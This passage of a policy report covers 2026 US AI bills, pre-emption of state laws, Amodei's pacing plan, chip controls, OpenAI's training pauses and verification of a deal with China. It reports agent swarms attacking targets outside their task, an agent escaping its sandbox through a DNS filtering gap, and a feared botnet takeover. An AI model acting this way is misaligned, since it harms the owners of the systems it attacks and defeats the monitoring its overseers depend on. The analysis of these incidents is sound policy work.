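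Bullock thinks judges would look at a law's effect as well as its wording, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law stopped states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California banned the sale of meat from certain pigs instead, and the court struck down the ban because its effect was to regulate slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid pre-emption by presenting a rule on training as a rule on sales. Besides the three frontier laws, Bullock expects the draft to pre-empt a Texas law against building AI for child sexual abuse material and a California law on training data. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to override the training-data law.

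Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework anyone has proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He would gladly trade the three frontier laws for federal versions of the same duties. He worries about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. Three years is a long time in AI, and GPT-4 was the best model three years before the draft appeared.

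Safety campaigners also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted one group as saying the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more members from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it went to two House committees the same day. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one before.

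| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has started training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly audit; register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Give a licensed verifier continuous access to assess its precautions |

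The tiers are one way to protect competition. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, said the bill would let smaller companies build instead of "navigating unnecessary federal red tape".

The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could presumably count the model's economic or military value among those benefits, which would make the national interest part of a safety assessment. This standard also makes the assessment harder, because two honest experts who agree that a model has a 1% chance of helping someone kill fifty people may still disagree about what benefits would justify the risk.

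The bill's strongest provision would let the commerce secretary stop a developer from building, releasing or even internally using a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. The secretary would have to state the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and would bear the burden of justifying it at a hearing. The developer could then go to court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

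No state law in the table contains anything like this. A provisional order followed by a final one could halt work on a model for 135 days, or three-quarters of a six-month lead. That would badly hurt one company, but the country's lead would shrink only by the gap between that company and the next American developer, which might be a few weeks.

The FRONTIER Act, which developers are supposed to welcome because it would replace state rules, is stricter than those rules. Anyone who believes that publishing a framework in California endangers the race with China should worry much more about the Act. Developers might still prefer it because it is predictable. Emergency orders under the Act would be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Act had been law in June 2026, Anthropic could have demanded written reasons and a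 hearing before its models had been offline for long, although the Commerce Department might have replied that its export directive rested on other grounds.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation considered the bill an improvement on the earlier draft, but objected to pre-emption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

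### From a ceiling to a floor

The July version would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the intended targets, so the bar appears meant to cover existing duties despite the word "new". States could still protect minors, regulate how companies use AI and decide what their own agencies buy. This is close to the one-for-one trade that Bullock had asked for.

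Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, report that many Democrats still considered the bill a nonstarter because of pre-emption, and that party leaders resented Trahan for bypassing them. She changed the bill after the midterms. According to a summary she released on 19 November, the federal duties would become a minimum instead of a maximum, and any state law that protects people more would survive. She has not released the full text.

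A federal floor would deny developers most of the benefit of pre-emption, because they would have federal duties everywhere and still have to watch for stricter state ones. It would at least give other states less reason to write basic transparency laws, which might slow the growth of the patchwork of state laws. For safety, the advantage is that Congress couldn't lock in rules that turn out to be too weak.

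Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published the outline of a competing House bill on the same day. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy likes that it would leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Jacobs presents unchecked AI as a threat to national security, while the White House usually presents national security as a reason to limit state regulation.

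### The Senate plan and the ban

In September, the bill that John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Cruz were negotiating in the Senate was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027, according to people involved who spoke to Gold (2026) for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. It would require developers to test for catastrophic risks and report them, and one draft would have let the government block unsafe models. Cruz's involvement is surprising after the moratorium. Thune said of the most advanced models that "guardrails there make sense to me", according to Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*.

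A day after the first report, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute about how far the bill should go. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election. The negotiators had not settled on a public text, so nobody outside the talks could be sure how the bill would affect state laws.

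Senator Maria Cantwell published her own framework in October. It called for "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts, but did not mention pre-emption. Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, responded that there would be no compromise until she was serious about pre-emption. Cantwell was in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee if her party won, so her silence on pre-emption matters more now than it did then.

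The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). State laws hardly matter to the debate over this bill, because a state could add little to a federal halt. The argument about China applies more fully to this bill than to the others, since it would stop training by every leading American developer while leaving Chinese ones free to continue. Its supporters would answer that staying ahead is worthless if the resulting system can't be controlled. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which would also slow frontier research but would let companies keep improving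 their models with people in charge.

### What could get past the president

The Democrats will need more than control of both chambers to make law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Hashim and Irwin expected that even a Democratic Congress would pass nothing on AI without some Republican support.

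A veto is not certain. Thune said in September that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Six days later Trump signed the accord, whose signatories accepted that it might make sense to write their commitments into law. A bill requiring outside audits and incident reports would add little to what the leading companies had already promised, so it would be hard to attack as helping China.

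Pre-emption is the most likely obstacle to a federal law. Trump wants federal law to override state law, and many Democrats will not vote for a bill that does. A federal minimum that let states set stricter rules would probably win more Democratic votes but lose the White House's support. Trump might also object to the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers, because he has defended the president's freedom to act against AI companies, and the Act would make officials give written reasons and defend them in court.

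One possible bargain would stop states from licensing models or limiting training, but leave them free to require publication, reporting and audits. Developers would no longer have to fear that a single state legislature could halt their work, which is the only part of the argument against a patchwork of state laws that bears much on the US lead in AI. States would keep the laws they have. The industry would get less than it asked for in 2025, but its bargaining position has weakened since then. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect at the start of January and will stay in force if Congress remains deadlocked.

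## Gaining time for safety: a longer lead or an agreement with China

A country that fears a rival can gain time for safety work by extending its lead and using part of it to proceed more cautiously, or by persuading the rival to slow down too. Amodei wants to start with a longer lead and add as much of a mutual slowdown as China will accept. President Trump still restricts some chip sales and has taken steps towards an incident hotline with Beijing, but he does not want American developers to slow down.

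### How much time a lead contains

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. Most estimates of America's lead are between four and eight months, so the lead alone would not provide that much time.

As a rough illustration with invented speeds, suppose America is six months ahead of China, measured by progress at America's present speed, and its developers then halve their speed. The effect on America's lead depends on how fast China moves.

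| China's speed, as a share of America's present speed | China draws level after | Delay gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 months | 6 months |
| 75% | 24 months | 12 months |
| 60% | 60 months | 30 months |

In the first row, American developers gain six months, the same length as their lead. Slowing down more gently would spread those six months over a longer period. To gain a year or more without losing the lead, the United States has to slow China down or start from further ahead. This is why Amodei calls for both slower development and measures against Chinese developers. Real progress is less regular, and Chinese developers who learn from American models would probably slow down somewhat even without such measures.

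Others think a year or two would not be nearly enough. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026).

### Chips, weights and copying

Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, often tens of thousands. American companies design most of them, and factories in Taiwan make them with equipment that only a few firms in allied countries can build. A Chinese developer that cannot buy enough chips has to train smaller models, run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. Controls on chip-making equipment work more slowly than controls on chips, by making it harder for China to produce its own.

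Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. He had no reason to praise American policy, so this is good evidence that the controls hurt, but it is harder to show that they lengthened the lead. The average gap of seven months estimated by Epoch AI covers years when the controls were already in force, and the gap was shorter at the end of 2025 than in May 2024. Without the controls, China might have caught up, or its developers might have had less reason to become so efficient.

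Smuggling weakens the controls. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The range is wide because little is known about the trade. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with his company's chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). A Chinese company can also rent chips in a data centre abroad without importing anything.

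Mowshowitz names three bills that Amodei supports in response. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a way to confirm their location, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over sales to China, and the MATCH Act would press allies to match American limits on chip-making equipment.

Controls also encourage China to become self-sufficient, because companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, writes that Huang and Amodei have been on opposite sides over China all year. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this objection, but over a decade it is a serious one. It matters less over the next two or three years, because chip factories take a long time to build and China cannot buy the most advanced machines for them. If the danger falls in those years, as Amodei believes, controls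 may be worth having even if they stop working in the 2030s.

Protecting model weights gains time by preventing a theft that could undo in a day what chip controls had achieved. A thief would still need chips to run the model for many users and to train its successor, so the two measures support each other. Good security slows research a little because staff lose easy access to their own models.

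The third measure is to stop distillation, which requires developers to recognise the customers who are doing it. The reported delay to Z.AI's flagship suggests that this can delay a Chinese company by weeks or months. But a developer can't block all of these customers without also inconveniencing honest ones.

A longer lead over China does not oblige American companies to use the extra time for safety, and each has domestic competitors close behind that give it a reason not to. Anthropic argues that America is most likely to succeed in engaging China on safety if it keeps a large advantage in computing power, and its employee Chhabra urged the Senate to keep the lead as large as possible. But Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Chip controls may therefore just let American companies race one another while further ahead of China, unless something at home makes them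 slow down.

### Amodei's plan for slowing down

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for this, but the July incident shows that a swarm can attack targets outside its task.

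He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so researchers could now make use of the extra time.

The September plan has three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access so that they could check its promises. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law hinders such agreements. Third, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei does not insist on this order, and Anthropic committed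 to the first step immediately.

His November essay turns the plan into five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes them at length:

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release, internal use or a training run.
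3. Embedded evaluators would have access to safety practices at every frontier company.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. A further rule would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Parekh points out that the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train, and that this idea got the least attention. It goes well beyond the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, because the government could stop a training run even when there is no imminent danger. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", a phrase that fairly describes what his company went through in June.

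For the speed limit, he suggests making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that if this rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from a forecasting model with very wide ranges. If they are roughly right, the rule would use up a third or more of a six-month lead, unless it slowed China too.

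There are two main ways to implement the fifth principle. One is to cap the computing power that a company may use for capabilities research, which is simple to state but treats careful and careless developers alike. The other is to block a model that passes a capability threshold unless its safety and security have improved to match. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers the second because it rewards developers for making models safer. Lifland prefers caps and thinks decisions to block a model will be contentious given today's science of risk assessment. Caps would also be easier to check in an agreement with China, because an inspector can count chips from outside, whereas someone has to examine a model to know whether it has passed a threshold.

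Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would offset slower development at home with chip controls, better security and a crackdown on distillation. Mowshowitz agrees that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The table above suggests that this is true if the precautions delay development by a few months, but doubtful if they delay it by the year or two Amodei mentioned in September, unless the measures against China work well.

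Anthropic has begun to apply some of the plan to itself. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on improving future models. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to work on alignment and the security of its weights. Lifland estimates that the two-week wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks if developers kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress. He estimates that postponing the training run would delay it by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

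### Support and objections

The day before Amodei's September essay appeared, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had told a staff meeting about the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. Altman and Musk then welcomed the essay. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies also signed a statement asking for "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

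Those who agree on the word "pacing" differ over who should enforce it. On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published their own. They called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would raise these limits only as safeguards were shown to work. Parekh notes that they named no government role and no means of enforcement. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

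Some critics say the plan helps China. Leavy sees two ways to win the AI race: owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, or reaching superintelligence first. He thinks slowing down would endanger both, and points out that users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Amodei wants somebody to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, which is impossible once its weights are on thousands of computers, so the plan would make it very hard to publish an American open-weight model at the frontier. But American developers already keep their best models closed for commercial reasons, so the plan would restrict something they seldom do. Leavy's point about superintelligence depends on the size of the lead and on whether the winner could control what it had built.

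Trump's former adviser David Sacks had told the companies to slow down without asking for anyone's permission. Amodei answered in November that one unsafe company could endanger the public even if most of the others behaved safely. There is also a legal difficulty, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, which is meant to stop cartels. Leicht notes that some people think the president could use that law to block such an agreement. One company could easily follow Sacks's advice, but several acting together might need the government's permission.

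Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, does not want a market leader to set the pace. He accepts that Amodei means what he says, but observes that every proposal benefits Anthropic, which was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He also asks who would pay the embedded evaluators. If they earn much less than the engineers they work beside, they will want jobs at Anthropic, and if the industry pays them equally well, they will depend on it. He argues that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the law puts them there and allows heavy fines.

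This is a serious objection to the voluntary first step. It applies less to the November essay, which calls for Congress to require evaluators and says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. A rule can also be good for both the public and Anthropic. But a company that helps write a rule is likely to choose one it can meet more easily than its competitors can, so legislators should get advice on the details from somebody else.

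Chinese critics object to combining caution about AI with containment of China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepts that China's cooperation will eventually be needed while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Some Americans agree, and *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) accuses him of agitating for an AI Cold War.

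Xiang describes the plan accurately. Amodei could reply that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on weapons while competing in almost everything else. But the two countries were roughly equal by then, and China may not want an agreement that would keep it behind.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped part of its training, a small test of whether a leading company can slow down alone. It announced the first pause on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's critical threshold for hacking skill. Axios reported that the pause would last two weeks and cover some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI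 Training*, reported that OpenAI moved resources to safety work.

The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search for information inside a closed environment. It reached a public chatbot outside through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numbers. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reported that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI abandoned that training run and decided to start another with more work on alignment.

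OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October, it later stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company barred internet access before resuming.

Together the pauses lasted about 25 days, shorter than one review under the June order, and neither stopped all of OpenAI's work. Customers could still use ChatGPT during the September pause. Astra was on sale by 11 September, within weeks of the August announcement, and as of December OpenAI still has one of the strongest models. So a company can stop some of its training for a few weeks and stay at the frontier.

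OpenAI's closest competitor, Anthropic, doesn't seem to have used the time to get ahead. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training after its own models' break-ins, 北京商报 reports. That is encouraging, though both companies were reacting to embarrassing incidents in the same few months. OpenAI was also so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, Siddiqui reports, so leaving training machines idle may have been less of a sacrifice than usual.

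The pauses are much weaker evidence about a year-long slowdown. OpenAI chose when to stop and restart, and it had a specific problem to fix. A company that slowed down out of general worry about future models would have no such obvious point at which to resume, and its investors would ask every month why it was still waiting.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 May 2026, and the two governments were planning a dialogue on AI by the summer. MacCarthy wrote in July that it might start just before the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month. He hoped the two sides would begin by exchanging information about risks and how to test for them, without expecting to agree on anything yet.

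In September Trump received Xi in Washington for a state visit. The White House then took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei's November essay welcomes these steps. They were a real change because they prepared for an emergency caused by AI in which the two governments would need to talk. But a hotline does not limit which AI models either country trains or require any testing.

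Despite the progress at the summit, Trump was still rejecting calls to work with China on safety in early October, The Star reported. This is compatible with accepting the hotline if he sees the hotline as a way to manage a crisis and joint safety work as giving away secrets. But it rules out the agreed limits on pace that Amodei's third step would need.

Beijing was no keener, and its foreign ministry dismissed the calls for slower development as "fearmongering". Singer thinks this response reflects the present rivalry, including fear that America wants to contain China's economy, and may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. China's approval rules and draft export controls suggest that it is open to some restraint but objects when an American company proposes it together with a chip embargo.

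### What rivals can share without losing ground

The hotline matters because an escaped model's actions can look like an act of war. If an American AI agent got out of a test and started breaking into Chinese banks, Chinese investigators would see an attack from American servers with American tools, and China might retaliate before anyone in Washington knew what had happened. American officials could use the hotline to explain that the attack was an accident, how to recognise the agent and how to block it. They would have to share some details of the failure, but almost nothing about how to build a better model.

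An AI hotline would work only if the other side answered. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and the Chinese side declined. A hotline also depends on domestic incident reporting, because it would be useless if the developer had not told its own government about the escape. The 72-hour reporting deadlines in the American laws would be much too long for an agent that was still attacking banks.

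Test methods are the next easiest thing to exchange. Two governments can agree on how to measure whether a model helps a novice make a virus, or how many attempts a hacking test should allow, while each keeps the actual tasks secret. MacCarthy wants a neutral standards body to set common tests for American and Chinese models, and authorised auditors to certify the results. A developer in Hangzhou could then show American customers that its model had passed. Some methods would have to stay private, because a detailed account of which steps in making a virus most people fail at would help someone trying to make one. Ways to make a model more obedient are also riskier to share than they sound, since an obedient model is more useful to an army.

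The two countries can also agree to rule out particular uses of AI. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up anything it wanted, and neither could check the other's command systems, but the statement made it a little harder for a general in either country to argue for automating that decision. A similar promise not to let AI agents attack power grids or hospitals would require them to give up more, because both countries prepare for cyberwar.

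A larger group might eventually be necessary. The Toda Peace Institute argues that a coalition of democracies cannot govern risks on the scale Amodei describes. It proposes a United Nations process on verification and a body with authority to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems. The plan would give a say to countries that have built no AI but would suffer from an AI-made epidemic. However, it would be slow, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown any wish to give such a body power over its best companies.

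### What inspectors could check

How well a limit on training works depends on how well compliance can be checked. Chips are the easiest part to check because they are physical objects made in a small number of factories, and inspectors could compare sales records with the machines they find. Large data centres are hard to hide because satellites can see their power lines and cooling equipment.

The size of a training run determines how visible it is. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, of which perhaps 40% are useful in practice. The table roughly estimates what a 90-day run would need, assuming each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

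| Operations in the training run | Chips for 90 days | Electrical power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | About 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10^25 | About 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 5 × 10^24 | About 1,600 | 2.3 megawatts |

The largest of these training runs needs as much electricity as a small city and would be hard to hide from a determined intelligence service. The smallest would fit in an ordinary commercial data centre, yet a run of that size was enough to train the main 2025 models of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI. A treaty that limited only runs above 10^26 operations would not have covered any of them. A much lower threshold would cover hundreds of harmless projects and require far more inspectors.

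A better training method leaves even less trace, since it can be a few pages of code in one researcher's head. A data centre where AI agents are designing their successor also looks from outside much like one where models answer customers' questions, so a ban on recursive self-improvement would be especially hard to police. Inspectors who measured only electricity and chips could not tell how capable a model was or whether a company had used it during a waiting period. They would need access to logs, staff and perhaps the model itself, and each government would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. Researchers are working on ways for chips to record what they do without revealing the developer's secrets, but Singer calls the science of verification nascent and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

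Efforts to lengthen America's lead also affect how well an agreement with China could be verified. Chips that confirm their location would help to catch smugglers now and could help treaty inspectors later. If export controls drive China to make all its chips at home, America will know less about how many chips China has. Smuggling also makes the total harder to know, because smuggled chips are missing from any inventory that Beijing would be willing to show.

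Weak checking is dangerous because an agreement binds whoever keeps it. Suppose a country would gain *G* by cheating successfully and lose *P* if the other side caught it, and that inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q*. Cheating pays if

(1 − *q*)*G* > *qP*, or *q* < *G*/(*G* + *P*).

If the gain and the penalty are equal, inspectors have to catch at least half of all cheating. If the gain is nine times the penalty, they have to catch at least 90%. A government that believes "whoever wins AI, wins" thinks the gain from cheating is enormous and will assume that its rival thinks so too, so it will want nearly perfect inspections before it slows down. Without them, each side returns to cutting precautions for fear that the other already has. Smaller promises, such as an agreement to report accidents, need less checking because neither side gains much by secretly breaking them.

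The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and went on to build the largest secret biological weapons programme in history. By contrast, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of each other's factories, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. An agreement on AI would be harder to verify, because training runs are much harder to count than missiles.

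American laboratories are a good place to test how much inspectors can verify, because the inspectors there speak the same language as the staff and the company has invited them in. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. If they cannot establish whether Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to develop the next one, visiting inspectors will not be able to do so at Alibaba.
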